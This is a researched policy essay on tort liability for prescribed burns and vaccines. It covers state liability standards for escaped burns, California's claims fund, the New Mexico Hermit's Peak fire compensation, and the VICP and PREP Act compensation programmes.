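| Standard | Careful burner | Careless burner | Reckless burner | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Pays | Pays | Pays | North Dakota, New Hampshire |
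| Negligence | Does not pay | Pays | Pays | Alabama, Texas |
| Gross negligence | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays | Florida, Georgia |

Negligence is the most common standard. Strict liability is rare, though counts differ because some laws are ambiguous. Yoder listed four states, and Wonkka and colleagues counted five. In Hawaii, for example, an escaped fire is enough to prove negligence unless the burner can rebut it, which is close to strict liability.

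States usually attach conditions to the gross negligence standard. In Florida, burners must hold a state certificate, write a burn plan, and have adequate firebreaks and personnel. Those who don't are liable for ordinary negligence. Georgia requires only a permit, and a state appeals court held in *Morgan v. Horton* (2011) that a landowner with a permit need exercise only slight diligence.

### Fewer escapes, but also fewer burns

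Yoder starts from a model of a landowner deciding whether to burn. In simplified form, the expected value of the burn to the owner is b − ρd(x) − wx, where b is the benefit of the burn, x is the amount of precaution, w is the cost of each unit of precaution, d(x) is the expected damage from an escape, and ρ is the strictness of liability. A higher ρ gives the owner more reason to take precautions, but it also makes every burn less attractive, so some owners whose burns were only just worthwhile stop burning. Escapes can therefore fall either because people burn more carefully or because they burn less.

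Yoder tested the model using federal records of wildfires from 1970 to 1985 and from 1996 to 2002. He identified fires that began as deliberate burns on private land and compared them across states with different laws. He adjusted for the number or severity of other wildfires, the value of farmland, population density and several other differences.

States with strict liability had about 12 percent fewer escaped fires than comparable states with a negligence rule, or roughly two fewer a year in an average state. The area these fires burned and the total cost of damage and firefighting were both over 90 percent lower, which saved an average state about $33,000 a year. Individual escaped fires were also about eight acres smaller, which suggests that owners took more care rather than just burning less often. They may also have given up their most dangerous burns.

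The records do not show how many burns people lit, so Yoder could not calculate the proportion that escaped. They also omit Connecticut, which left only three strict-liability states in the comparison. Those states may differ from the others in ways the adjustments did not account for.

Wonkka and colleagues used permits from 2008 to 2013 to study how much people burn on private land in five south-eastern states. They included only counties on state borders where the two states had different liability standards. Landowners on the two sides have similar weather and vegetation, so a difference in how much they burn is more likely to be due to the law.

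Counties with a gross negligence standard issued permits to burn an average of 7.6 percent of their private forest, pasture and range each year, compared with 4.1 percent in counties across the border where ordinary negligence applied. After adjusting for income, education and population density, the estimated gap was 9.7 percent of the land, or about 7,900 hectares per county. This adjusted gap is larger than the 7.6 percent average in the gross negligence counties, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

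The gap also shrank from 4.9 percentage points in 2008 to 2.1 in 2013. The researchers suggest that drought limited burning in the later years.

Florida and Georgia were the only states in the study with a gross negligence standard, and Georgia was also the only one that required nothing beyond a permit. Along most of the borders, landowners with less liability therefore also had fewer requirements to meet. The study found no significant effect from the extra requirements, but it relied largely on counties along Florida's border with Alabama to separate their effect from that of liability.

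Together, the two studies found that stricter liability reduces both prescribed burns and escapes. They cannot show how many escapes it prevents for each burn it deters, because they examined different changes in the law. Yoder's main result comes from comparing strict liability with negligence, while Wonkka and colleagues compared negligence with gross negligence.

The evidence on whether gross negligence rules lead to more escapes is weaker. Yoder's 2005 paper found no clear effect across all states. Among private contractors in the South, escapes mostly seemed more frequent or severe under these rules, but only one of the five measures was statistically significant. The published version, *Liability, regulation, and endogenous risk* (Yoder 2008), found more escapes in gross negligence states but no higher costs, according to Wonkka and colleagues. If people in those states simply burned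 more, we would expect more escapes.

Neither study estimated how many wildfires the additional burns prevented. If strict liability saves only $33,000 a year in a typical state, it could do more harm than good by preventing a small number of useful burns. But the average can be misleading because a few escapes cause most of the damage. The Lower North Fork Fire alone destroyed property worth over 300 times that annual saving.

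Yoder also comes closest to testing how federal employees respond to liability. State liability law had no consistent effect on escapes from burns that public employees lit on federal land. In western states, however, escapes from these burns were fewer or smaller where the state required permits, allowed burn bans or imposed criminal penalties for negligence. Federal employees are subject to the federal Act wherever they work, so these results don't show how they would respond if Congress changed it. The results do suggest that direct rules can influence an agency even when state tort law doesn't.

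### Exchanging liability for training

From 1990, Florida required a certified burn manager to be present at the burn and have a written prescription. In 1999 the state added requirements for personnel, equipment and firebreaks, and made burners who met all the conditions liable only for gross negligence.

Reducing liability for certified burners gives landowners a reason to accept the training. Wonkka and colleagues point out that where a state applies the same standard to everyone, a certified burner faces the same liability as an untrained one, so there is little to gain from taking a course. Yoder's results for southern contractors support Florida's approach. Laws establishing certified burn managers were associated with fewer and less severe escapes, and the association was statistically significant for four of the five measures.

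The conditions also limit how far a gross negligence rule protects careless people. In Florida, a certified burner who leaves out the required firebreak loses the protection, so the neighbour has to prove only ordinary negligence. A careless decision that breaks none of the conditions is still protected, and the neighbour bears the loss. Wonkka and colleagues suggest that neighbours will respond by clearing brush around their homes and building with fire-resistant materials. Some probably will, but others may be unable to afford it, and clearing brush around a home doesn't protect crops or timber.

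Tennessee tried to copy the Florida model in 2012. Its House of Representatives passed a gross negligence bill with one vote against, but a few days before the Senate hearing, the Lower North Fork Fire, an escaped prescribed burn, was on the front pages. Opponents said the bill would leave burners unaccountable, and its supporters accepted an ordinary negligence standard to save the training programme.

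### California's claims fund

California has combined a narrower reduction in liability with public money for victims. Under a law passed in 2021, burners do not have to reimburse the government for fighting an escaped fire if they meet certain conditions and are not grossly negligent. One condition is that a certified "burn boss", a person trained to plan and run burns, has approved the plan. Neighbours can still sue for ordinary negligence.

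Burners were exposed to claims from neighbours, and few could buy insurance against those claims. According to the California Wildfire and Forest Resilience Task Force's *Prescribed Fire Liability Pilot*, private insurers did not offer coverage because they considered the risk high and there were too few private burns to make the business attractive. California's legislature therefore set aside $20 million in 2021 and passed a law in 2022 creating the Prescribed Fire Claims Fund, which covers up to $2 million in losses from each burn.

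To qualify, a burn had to be led by a burn boss or, for a traditional tribal burn, a cultural fire practitioner. The state fire department, CAL FIRE, also had to approve the burn plan beforehand. The task force's *Prescribed Fire Liability Claims Fund Pilot* explains that the state hoped a good record would persuade private insurers to return.

The fund could pay only ten claims at the $2 million maximum. When it opened in 2023, it could cover up to 200 projects at a time, according to Lookout Santa Cruz. This is workable if escapes are as rare as advocates of prescribed burning say. If 1 percent of 200 burns escaped, the two claims would cost the fund at most $4 million. But losses from a serious fire could greatly exceed $2 million, and the burner would remain liable for the rest.

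By May 2026 the fund had not awarded any claims. The California Assembly's *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), a legislative analysis, cites this as evidence that well-planned burns are low-risk. The strength of that evidence depends on how many burns the fund has covered. Even if one burn in a hundred led to a claim, the chance of seeing no claims in a hundred burns would be about 37 percent.

A fund can be useful without paying any claims if it persuades people to burn who would otherwise be afraid to. To tell whether it has, researchers would need to know how many of the covered burns would have happened without it.

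California has since expanded the fund. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom opened it by executive order to volunteer fire departments and local conservation districts. In September 2026 he signed the Good Fire Act, which makes the fund permanent and opens it to everyone except CAL FIRE and the federal government, according to CalMatters' *AB 1699* (2026). The fund had been due to close to new claims at the start of 2028.

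The Act also relaxes some of the conditions. CAL FIRE no longer has to approve a plan that a burn boss has reviewed and approved, although the burner must submit it to the fund before lighting the fire. The department may waive its inspection of the site. Burn bosses must now renew their certificates every three years instead of every year, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate wildfire prevention projects, strengthen fire response* (2026).

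These changes should make it easier to burn on short notice when the weather is right. They also remove an outside check just as the state takes on more of the financial risk, so more now depends on how well burn bosses judge their own plans. If the fund pays a claim, CAL FIRE must report to the legislature within a year and propose any changes to the law.

Washington has considered a similar fund, also with a limit of $2 million per claim. CSG West's *Prescribed fire bills Feb. 15* (2026), a list of bills in western states, says the fund would exclude losses from negligent or criminal acts. It would therefore mainly help neighbours who could not win a lawsuit, and would do less to reassure a burner who fears being found negligent.

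The California Fire Science Consortium (2022) observes that a fund can protect burners in states with strict liability and compensate neighbours in states where the burner is not liable. Compensating neighbours can therefore make a gross negligence standard fairer, but it does not replace the lost incentive to be careful. The conditions for joining the fund, or some other rule, have to provide that incentive.

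### Why else people don't burn

Landowners often say that they avoid burning because they fear being sued. *Liability and Prescribed Fire* (2018) agrees that this fear is a major deterrent, but concludes that the risk of escape is too low for burning to be considered dangerous. It recommends reducing liability, explaining the risks better, and expanding local burn associations, in which neighbouring landowners share labour and equipment, train new members, and may also share the cost of insurance.

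If landowners are merely misinformed, informing them would be a better remedy than taking away their neighbours' right to sue. But their fear may be more reasonable than a 1 percent escape rate suggests. A farmer might sensibly refuse a 1 percent chance of losing the farm, particularly when, as in the brush fire example, much of the benefit of the burn goes to other people.

Liability is only one of several obstacles to prescribed burning. *To insure or not to insure* (2020) cites a national report by Melvin, which concluded that the main obstacles were weather, smoke rules and a lack of capacity to burn safely. The same report found that prescribed burning fell nationally from 12.8 million acres in 2011 to 11.3 million in 2017, although it increased in the West.

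These findings are compatible with the evidence about lawsuits. Landowners who have never burned may decide against it because of liability before they have to find a crew or get permission to make smoke. People who burn regularly have already accepted the legal risk, so they are more likely to complain about the other obstacles. One obstacle can also make another worse. CSG West's *Prescribed burning Overview* (2026) notes that fear of financial ruin can make managers so cautious that they miss the few days on which burning is safe.

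Reducing liability will therefore achieve little where there are no trained crews or where smoke rules allow burning on only a handful of days. This is one reason the results from the South-East may not apply elsewhere. Wonkka and colleagues chose that region for its good records, and excluded states such as California partly because local air and water rules would have complicated the comparison. A gross negligence rule might increase burning by less in the West, where accumulated fuel is of most concern.

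Smoke rules are also harder to dismiss as over-deterrence, because smoke harms people even when the fire stays where the crew intended. The victims may be too many, and each harmed too little, to sue. A regulator can limit the number of burns on a given day, which a court deciding an individual claim cannot easily do. But regulators should weigh the smoke from burns against the smoke from the wildfires those burns would prevent.

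### The fire in New Mexico

On April 6, 2022, the Forest Service lit a prescribed burn in the Santa Fe National Forest in New Mexico, during a severe drought and in erratic winds. It escaped the same day and became the Hermit's Peak Fire. On April 19 another fire appeared at nearby Calf Canyon, where Forest Service crews had burned piles of wood in January and the remains had smoldered beneath the surface. The two fires merged and grew into the largest and most destructive wildfire in the state's recorded history.

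The Forest Service accepted responsibility. That September, Congress passed the Hermit's Peak/Calf Canyon Fire Assistance Act. Victims could then apply to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) for relatively quick but limited compensation, or sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act and perhaps recover more, much later. People who applied to FEMA did not have to prove negligence or deal with the *Berkovitz* test.

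Congress eventually provided $5.45 billion. By June 23, 2026, FEMA had paid over $3.51 billion on about 24,500 claims, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *FEMA Provides Over $3.5 Billion To Survivors*. That averages roughly $143,000 per claim. The $5.45 billion is over 270 times the size of California's claims fund, which was never meant for a disaster on this scale.

The fire is a serious problem for the argument that burners should not be liable, because even slightly more careless burning could be very expensive if it led to another such fire. But leaving the fuel in place can also lead to one. Deciding which danger is greater requires knowing how many large wildfires prescribed burns prevent, which no liability study has measured.

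The case also suggests that agencies have reasons besides lawsuits to be cautious. In May 2022, long before any court could have ruled on the fire, the Forest Service suspended all its prescribed burns for a 90-day safety review. A public disaster threatens an agency's reputation and its officials' careers whether or not anyone can sue. Because officials already have strong reasons to avoid an escape, the argument for federal liability as a deterrent is weaker, and abolishing liability would remove only some of the pressure against burning.

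Compensation is the harder issue. The New Mexico Act shows how taxpayers can compensate the victims Leach feared his proposal would leave destitute. But Congress passed the Act after the fire and only for that fire. Someone who loses a barn to a smaller federal burn cannot count on Congress to do the same, and without a right to sue could be left with nothing.

The payments have also been slower and less complete than many victims expected. On Land's *Failing to Deliver* reports that FEMA admitted missing the 180-day deadline for some claims. An inspector general found that the claims office had not made required reports to Congress, which created a risk that the money would run out before the office paid every valid claim. In April 2026 two of the Act's sponsors still complained of "unacceptable delays," as quoted in Senator Ben Ray Luján's *Luján, Leger Fernández Demand Accountability*.

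Floods still run off the land the fire burned, and in September 2026 New Mexico was suing FEMA for over $61 million that it says the agency owes for flood control and debris removal by the National Guard (Jones 2026, *New Mexico wants FEMA to pay for years of wildfire recovery costs*).

Victims have also disputed what the Act covers. FEMA interpreted it as paying only for economic losses, not for distress or the disruption of people's lives. Ten people who had lost their homes and all their possessions challenged this, as did two others who had been forced to leave their property. A district court ruled in their favour in 2024, but the Tenth Circuit reversed the decision on November 17, 2026. It held in *Dolan v. Federal Emergency Management Agency* that Congress had not clearly waived the government's immunity for such claims under the Act. Victims who want compensation for their suffering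 must therefore bring a tort suit, which is slower and allows the government to invoke the discretionary function exception.

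## Vaccines and emergency medicines

Congress accepted responsibility for the New Mexico fire after the fact, but in 1976 it took on liability for a vaccine before anyone had received a dose, because the manufacturers would not supply it otherwise.

A vaccine maker is a risk mitigator, much like the landowner who burns brush. Each vaccinated person is less likely to infect others, but the maker earns nothing from protecting those others. Vaccines also go to millions of healthy people, some of whom will fall ill soon afterwards by chance. Suppose 40 million people receive a harmless vaccine, and an unrelated nerve disease strikes one person in 100,000 each year. About 46 of the vaccinated people will develop the disease within six weeks of the injection. All 46 will have some reason to suspect the vaccine, and if they sue, the maker will have to pay its lawyers even if it wins every case.

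### The swine flu programme of 1976

In early 1976 an army recruit at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine flu that experts thought was related to the virus behind the 1918–19 pandemic. At President Ford's urging, Congress appropriated $135 million to vaccinate the country, according to the law review article *Apportioning Liability in Mass Inoculations*. In mid-June the parent company of Parke-Davis, one of four vaccine manufacturers, told Ford that its insurer had withdrawn liability cover for the programme. The other three reported similar problems.

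Klein, in a history of the programme for History.com, notes that the schedule left no time for the usual years of experiments and trials. Insurers therefore had little basis for estimating side effects, and they feared the cost of defending groundless suits. By the end of July they were refusing to cover the makers on any terms.

Congress had hesitated to pass the Swine Flu Act, but it did so in August after a deadly pneumonia broke out among American Legion members in Philadelphia. People briefly feared the pneumonia was swine flu, but it was the first known outbreak of Legionnaires' disease. The Act required anyone claiming injury to sue the United States instead of the manufacturers, under the same Federal Tort Claims Act that governs suits over federal burns. CaseBriefsCo's *McDonald v. United States* explains that claimants could rely on strict liability or breach of warranty as well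 as negligence. They therefore had more ways to win than the victims of an escaped federal burn.

The government could still recover money from a manufacturer whose negligence caused an injury. This was a sensible precaution, since one company had already produced 2 million doses against the wrong strain. Manufacturers were not liable for side effects that careful production could not prevent, and they did not have to defend themselves against claims from everyone who fell ill.

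Vaccination began on October 1 and reached more than 40 million people, but the swine flu pandemic never came. Officials stopped the vaccinations in mid-December after finding what Chief Judge Stapleton, in *Gaul v. United States* (1984), called "a strong statistical association" with Guillain-Barré syndrome, an immune attack on the nerves that can cause paralysis or death. More than 500 vaccinated people developed the syndrome and about 30 died. Some would have fallen ill anyway, and the usual estimate is that the vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

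Joseph Califano, who became health secretary in 1977, adopted a policy of compensating people who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after swine flu vaccination, without making them prove negligence. In *Unthank v. United States*, a court relied partly on that policy to award damages for a neurological disorder, although it did "not find the government negligent." The government received about 4,000 claims and paid roughly $90 million, or a little over $2 for each person vaccinated.

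The programme went ahead soon after Congress acted, which is strong evidence that liability can stop a vaccine. It is less clear that removing the obstacle did any good. The insurers had refused partly because nobody knew how safe the vaccine was, and with hindsight the country would have been better off without the vaccine. But if the pandemic had arrived, a delay over insurance could have killed far more people than Guillain-Barré did.

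### Whooping cough and the 1986 Act

The next crisis involved DTP, an established vaccine that protected children against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). Its pertussis component contained whole killed bacteria, which often caused fevers and sometimes seizures. Parents began to sue, believing the vaccine had also caused permanent brain damage.

The Supreme Court later summarised the effects in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Plaintiffs filed nine product liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but over 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle Laboratories, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. Its production problems in 1984 led to shortages. The list price of a dose rose from 37 cents in 1982 to $11.40 in 1986.

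Later research cast doubt on the claim behind many of these suits, that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage. Large studies did not establish such a link, and geneticists found that some of the affected children had a genetic form of epilepsy. In CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation*, the law professor Dorit Reiss writes that most plaintiffs lost even at the time and wanted an easier way to obtain compensation. Manufacturers wanted fewer lawsuits, and the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 gave each side part of what it wanted.

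The Act created the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026), an injured person must file a petition against the health secretary in a federal court before suing a manufacturer, or the person who gave the injection, for more than $1,000. A judicial officer called a special master hears the case. The petitioner doesn't have to show that anyone was at fault or that the vaccine was defective.

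Petitioners can win compensation most easily through the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists vaccines, injuries and the period in which symptoms must begin. For example, the Table includes shoulder injuries, which a badly placed needle can cause, if they begin within 48 hours. The special master presumes that the vaccine caused a listed injury unless the government proves another cause. For other injuries, the petitioner must show that the vaccine more likely than not caused them, using a plausible medical theory, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing.

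The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2025), which helps run the programme, explains that awards come from a trust fund financed by a tax of $0.75 for each disease a dose prevents. A measles, mumps and rubella shot is therefore taxed $2.25. The fund covers medical costs and lost wages, with up to $250,000 for pain and suffering and $250,000 for a death. It usually pays the petitioner's lawyers even if the petition fails.

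Manufacturers presumably pass much of the tax on to buyers, so the people who benefit from vaccination share the cost of the injuries. This avoids a problem in the brush fire example, where removing liability left the loss with a neighbour who might gain nothing from the burn. Manufacturers can also predict a 75-cent tax much more easily than a verdict.

Petitioners may reject the result and sue. They may also leave if the special master hasn't decided the case within 240 days. But the Act restricts what they can then sue for, and the extent of this restriction was the issue in *Bruesewitz*.

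### Why plaintiffs cannot challenge a vaccine's design

Hannah Bruesewitz had seizures after a dose of DTP in 1992, when she was six months old. The VICP rejected her claim, and her parents sued the manufacturer, arguing that it should have developed a safer pertussis vaccine.

The 1986 Act protects a manufacturer if an injury "resulted from side effects that were unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. The parents argued that a side effect was avoidable if a safer design would have prevented it. On that reading, a jury would have to decide in each case whether the company could have made a safer vaccine.

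The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to two. Justice Scalia reasoned that the Act mentions preparation and warnings but not design, so a court must take the vaccine's design as given. Plaintiffs can therefore still sue over a contaminated batch or an inadequate warning, but they cannot argue that the company should have sold a different vaccine.

Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justice Ginsburg. She argued that the ruling left nobody to ensure that manufacturers kept improving their designs, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require a new vaccine to be the safest possible. Scalia answered that the FDA and other federal bodies monitor vaccine safety, and that Congress had entrusted design to them instead of to juries.

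The history of pertussis vaccines gives some support to both sides of the debate over liability. In the 1990s, after gaining protection from lawsuits, American manufacturers replaced the whole-cell vaccine with an acellular one, which uses only parts of the bacterium and causes fewer reactions, but Japan had been using acellular vaccines since 1981. The newer vaccine's protection fades faster, and a jury that heard only from an injured child's family could easily overlook the whooping cough cases that the older design would have prevented.

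### The PREP Act

The 1986 Act mainly covers routine vaccines. For emergencies, Congress passed the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act in December 2005. It limits liability for "covered countermeasures", which can be vaccines, drugs, tests or devices used against an epidemic or another threat to health.

The protection begins when the health secretary issues a declaration. The secretary must find that a disease or other threat is a public health emergency, or that there is a credible risk it will become one. The declaration specifies the products, activities and period it covers, and the Act bars courts from reviewing the secretary's decision.

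The immunity covers manufacturers, distributors, officials who plan vaccination programmes, and people authorised to prescribe or administer the product. It bars nearly all claims for losses related to the product's use. The Department of Health and Human Services, in its *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026), gives two examples of claims it considers barred: "negligence by a manufacturer in creating a vaccine" and negligence by a doctor who prescribes the wrong dose. The 1986 Act would allow the first claim if the negligence led to a faulty batch.

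The only exception to this immunity is for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knew there was no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that very probably outweighed the benefit. The evidence must be clear and convincing, and the plaintiff must sue in federal court in Washington, D.C. Wilful misconduct is much harder to prove than gross negligence, for which a certified burner in Florida can still be liable. A manufacturer that recklessly skipped a safety check to save time would probably be immune.

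The secretary can largely decide how much a declaration covers and how long it lasts. The COVID-19 declaration dates from March 2020. The formal public health emergency ended in May 2023, but HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended the immunity to the end of 2029, on the grounds that there was a credible risk of another emergency. The immunity covers fully licensed COVID-19 vaccines as well as products that the FDA has authorised only for emergency use.

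A declaration can also be narrow. In May 2026, after an outbreak of Andes virus on a cruise ship killed three people, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. issued a declaration covering one antiviral drug, favipiravir. It applied only to voluntary use under an FDA-supervised research protocol, by people who might have been exposed on the ship and by their close contacts. The immunity lasted until July 18, with another month to dispose of leftover supplies.

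### Two compensation programmes

People injured by a covered countermeasure can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP), which HRSA also runs. The table combines the programmes' rules with figures through August 1, 2026, from HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) and figures through June 1 from HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

| | VICP (1986 Act) | CICP (PREP Act) |
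|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters in a federal court | Health department officials |
| Time limit for filing | Three years from first symptoms | One year from receiving the product |
| Proof for unlisted injuries | More likely than not | "Compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Claimant's lawyers | Usually paid, win or lose | Not paid |
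| Claims filed | 30,096 | 14,760 |
| Claims decided | 26,670 | 8,004 |
| Found eligible | 13,310 (50%) | 149 (2%) |
| Time taken | Two to three years on average | Thousands of claims pending for over two years |

The VICP's success rate is now higher than 50 percent. The program's total petitions include thousands of failed ones alleging that vaccines caused autism. Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025) counts 1,713 petitions decided between June 2024 and November 2025, about 85 percent of which led to compensation. Adults file nearly all petitions, and most involve the influenza vaccine.

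About 60 percent of these awards come from settlements in which the government has not accepted that the vaccine was responsible, so they do not measure how often vaccines cause injuries. Awards are also rare, with 11,050 people who filed petitions between 2006 and 2024 having received compensation, while manufacturers distributed 5.65 billion doses in those years. HRSA describes this as about one person per million doses, although its figures come to nearly two.

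The VICP has paid petitioners about $5 billion, which is 89 percent of what the fund has spent on awards and lawyers. In 2025 the share was 69 percent. Both shares are higher than the 46 percent that Justia estimated reaches claimants in the tort system, though HRSA's figures leave out the cost of running the programme.

The programme is much slower than Congress intended. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2014 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, which put the average time for petitions filed since 1999 at five and a half years, or three and a half without the autism cases. HRSA's current average of two to three years is shorter but still well over the 240-day target. The law allows only eight special masters.

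The CICP is slower still. MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024) reports the GAO's finding that the programme received 491 claims in its first decade and then 13,333 because of the pandemic. By June 2024, it had decided about a quarter of the pandemic claims. Two years later, 6,745 COVID-19 claims were still pending. Only about 800 had arrived since June 2024, so roughly 5,900 had been pending for at least two years.

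By June 2026 the CICP had paid 90 people. Some awards are tiny, such as the $30.93 that HRSA (2025) lists for someone who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after a 2009 flu vaccine. The programme pays only medical costs and lost income that insurance or other benefits have not covered, plus a death benefit. Carrier Management (2020) reported that officials made decisions in secret, that claimants could not appeal to a judge, and that the programme had four employees when COVID-19 vaccination began.

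Officials reject claims on medical grounds less often than the 2 percent success rate suggests. They denied 3,081 claims because required records were missing and 2,673 because the claims were filed late. Another 1,682 failed because the claimant could not prove the cause or had no covered injury. If we leave out all denials except these 1,682, about 8 percent of claims succeeded. That is still far below the VICP's rate, but these claims may also be weaker, since a lawyer has usually reviewed a VICP petitioner's case before it is filed. The lack of paid lawyers may also explain some of the missing records and missed deadlines.

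One argument for a strict standard is that officials know little about a new product's side effects and millions of people receive it within a few months, so a lenient standard would compensate many people for illnesses they would have had anyway. This does not justify the lack of an appeal or a one-year deadline, which can expire before doctors have recognised the side effect. The VICP is more generous without exposing manufacturers to more lawsuits, so immunity does not require poor compensation.

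### Did less liability mean more vaccines?

In *Changing Rules in Tort Law and the Market for Childhood Vaccines* (1994), the economist Richard Manning compared the price of DTP with that of DT, a vaccine for diphtheria and tetanus that lacked the pertussis component and attracted few lawsuits. DTP's price rose far more than DT's once the litigation began, and Manning attributed most of the increase to liability.

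The comparison is persuasive because the two vaccines had similar ingredients and buyers, so general inflation or stricter regulation would have affected both. It does not entirely separate the cost of lawsuits from the lack of competition, because Lederle gained more power to raise its price when two of the three manufacturers left. Liability probably drove them out, but part of the increase was still profit for Lederle rather than the cost of claims.

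*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Amy Finkelstein, 2004) examines research after three federal policies made particular vaccines more profitable: the liability protection of 1986, a 1991 recommendation that all infants receive hepatitis B vaccine, and Medicare's 1993 decision to pay for flu shots. It compares clinical trials of new vaccines against the affected diseases with trials for similar diseases that the policies did not affect. The policies were associated with about two and a half times as many new trials.

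Finkelstein found no similar increase in earlier stages of research, so companies may mostly have been testing vaccines they had already begun to develop. Her overall estimate also combines the 1986 Act with two policies that increased demand but did not change liability. The estimate is good evidence that vaccine makers respond to expected profits, which lower liability increases, but it does not show how many of the extra trials were due to immunity. Some American trials of acellular pertussis vaccine might have taken place anyway, given Japan's experience with it.

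The vaccine supply was fragile for reasons besides liability. The number of companies making vaccines for Americans was already falling before the DTP suits, and in 2001 and 2002, long after the 1986 Act, the country ran short of eight of the eleven routine childhood vaccines. Low prices, expensive factories and production failures can drive out manufacturers or interrupt supply whatever the liability rules are.

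Companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in under a year with PREP Act immunity, but they also had billions of dollars in federal funding and advance orders, so it is hard to tell how much the immunity mattered. The swine flu programme remains the clearest case of liability's effect on vaccine supply because the money, the orders and most of the production were already in place when insurance became the obstacle.

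### Weaker incentives for safety

Grey (2025), in *Removing Torts*, argues for a presumption against immunity because lawsuits can expose and deter substandard conduct. She would require a government to identify the public interest at stake, assess how serious the threat from lawsuits is, and tailor any immunity to interfere with tort law as little as possible.

By those standards, the 1986 Act is fairly easy to defend. Congress had seen the suits, the price increases and the shortages, and it left manufacturers liable for badly made vaccines. The PREP Act often grants immunity before anyone knows whether manufacturers would refuse to supply a product, and it protects careless production too.

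Careless production is a serious danger with vaccines. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories released batches of polio vaccine that contained live virus, which paralysed more than 150 people and killed ten. Some of the victims were relatives and neighbours who caught polio from vaccinated children. A jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but held it liable for breach of warranty. Under a PREP Act declaration, victims of a similar accident today would have to apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) instead of suing the manufacturer, even if they could prove negligence.

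The usual reply is that regulators now prevent most such accidents. The FDA inspects factories and licenses vaccines only after large trials, and health agencies monitor injuries afterwards. In 1999 this monitoring linked the first rotavirus vaccine to a rare bowel obstruction, and the manufacturer withdrew it about a year after licensing. A company that sells a dangerous vaccine also loses future sales. But in an emergency, regulators have less evidence and are under pressure to move quickly. The PREP Act therefore removes liability when regulation is likely to be weakest.

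In 1976, the government took a middle course in which it handled claims itself and could then recover money from negligent manufacturers. Congress could restore that arrangement for emergencies without letting patients sue manufacturers. Manufacturers would again face some uncertainty, but less than they would from thousands of separate lawsuits.

The excise tax could also reward safety. At first, the rate roughly reflected how many injuries Congress expected from each vaccine, so the tax was $4.56 on a dose of DTP and six cents on a dose of DT. Since 1997 the rate has been the same for each disease a vaccine prevents, so a manufacturer doesn't pay less tax if it makes its vaccine safer.

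### Loss of public trust

Grey also warns that people may lose confidence in the government's ability to protect them if it shields an industry from lawsuits. Opponents of vaccination often cite immunity as evidence that manufacturers know their products are unsafe. *Kennedy faces anti-vax anger over hantavirus treatment legal protections* (2026) reports that even the narrow declaration for favipiravir angered some of Kennedy's own supporters. Kennedy, who had spent years criticising vaccine makers, defended the declaration, saying it "helps remove barriers to research and response efforts," as quoted in The New American's *Kennedy's Hantavirus PREP Act Declaration Reopens Emergency Powers Debate*.

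It is hard to tell whether immunity from liability makes people less willing to accept vaccines. ASHE's *HHS to end emergency authorization for COVID-19 drugs, medical devices* reports that vaccine exemptions among American kindergartners rose from 3.6 to 4.2 percent in the 2025–26 school year. But the 1986 Act had been in force for nearly four decades by then, so it probably doesn't explain the rise.

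Lawsuits can also damage trust in vaccines. The DTP litigation publicised a claim that the vaccine caused brain damage, which later research did not support. The VICP can do better when it works in public. In 2009 and 2010, its special masters heard expert witnesses from both sides and published detailed decisions rejecting the theory that vaccines caused autism. The CICP decides claims in secret, which does nothing to reduce suspicion, and an injured person who waits years for a refusal may well become a critic of vaccination.

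### Changes by late 2026

The main legal protections were still in place in late 2026. HHS announced in June that it would end the emergency authorisations for COVID-19 devices on December 26, 2026, and those for drugs and biological products on June 29, 2027. This will not end the immunity for licensed COVID-19 vaccines, which is covered by a separate declaration that runs to 2029.

Some plaintiffs use the 240-day rule to get around the VICP. Since 2022 hundreds of people have sued Merck over Gardasil, its vaccine against human papillomavirus. The Congressional Research Service reports that one attorney had filed and then withdrawn about 320 petitions so that clients could sue. In 2025 a federal appeals court held that anyone who filed a petition too late could not sue the manufacturer afterwards. Congress could discourage these withdrawals by extending the deadline or refusing to pay lawyers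 for petitions they never meant to pursue. But if it did so without hiring more special masters, people with genuine claims would wait longer.

A bill by Representatives Lloyd Doggett and Lloyd Smucker would add special masters, give claimants five years to file, and raise the $250,000 limits, which have not changed since 1986. It would also transfer COVID-19 vaccine claims from the CICP to the VICP. Reiss supports the bill but notes that Congress has let many earlier attempts at reform lapse.

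The Trump administration has focused on vaccine recommendations and on finding injuries. In August 2026 the president signed an order scaling back childhood vaccinations. The order would recommend splitting the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into separate shots (Hallas, 2026, *WATCH LIVE*). In October Kennedy announced a clinic for vaccine injuries at the National Institutes of Health, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Better monitoring could replace some of the information that lawsuits used to produce. But paying for reports will increase the number of coincidental illnesses in the data, so researchers will need to compare vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated people.

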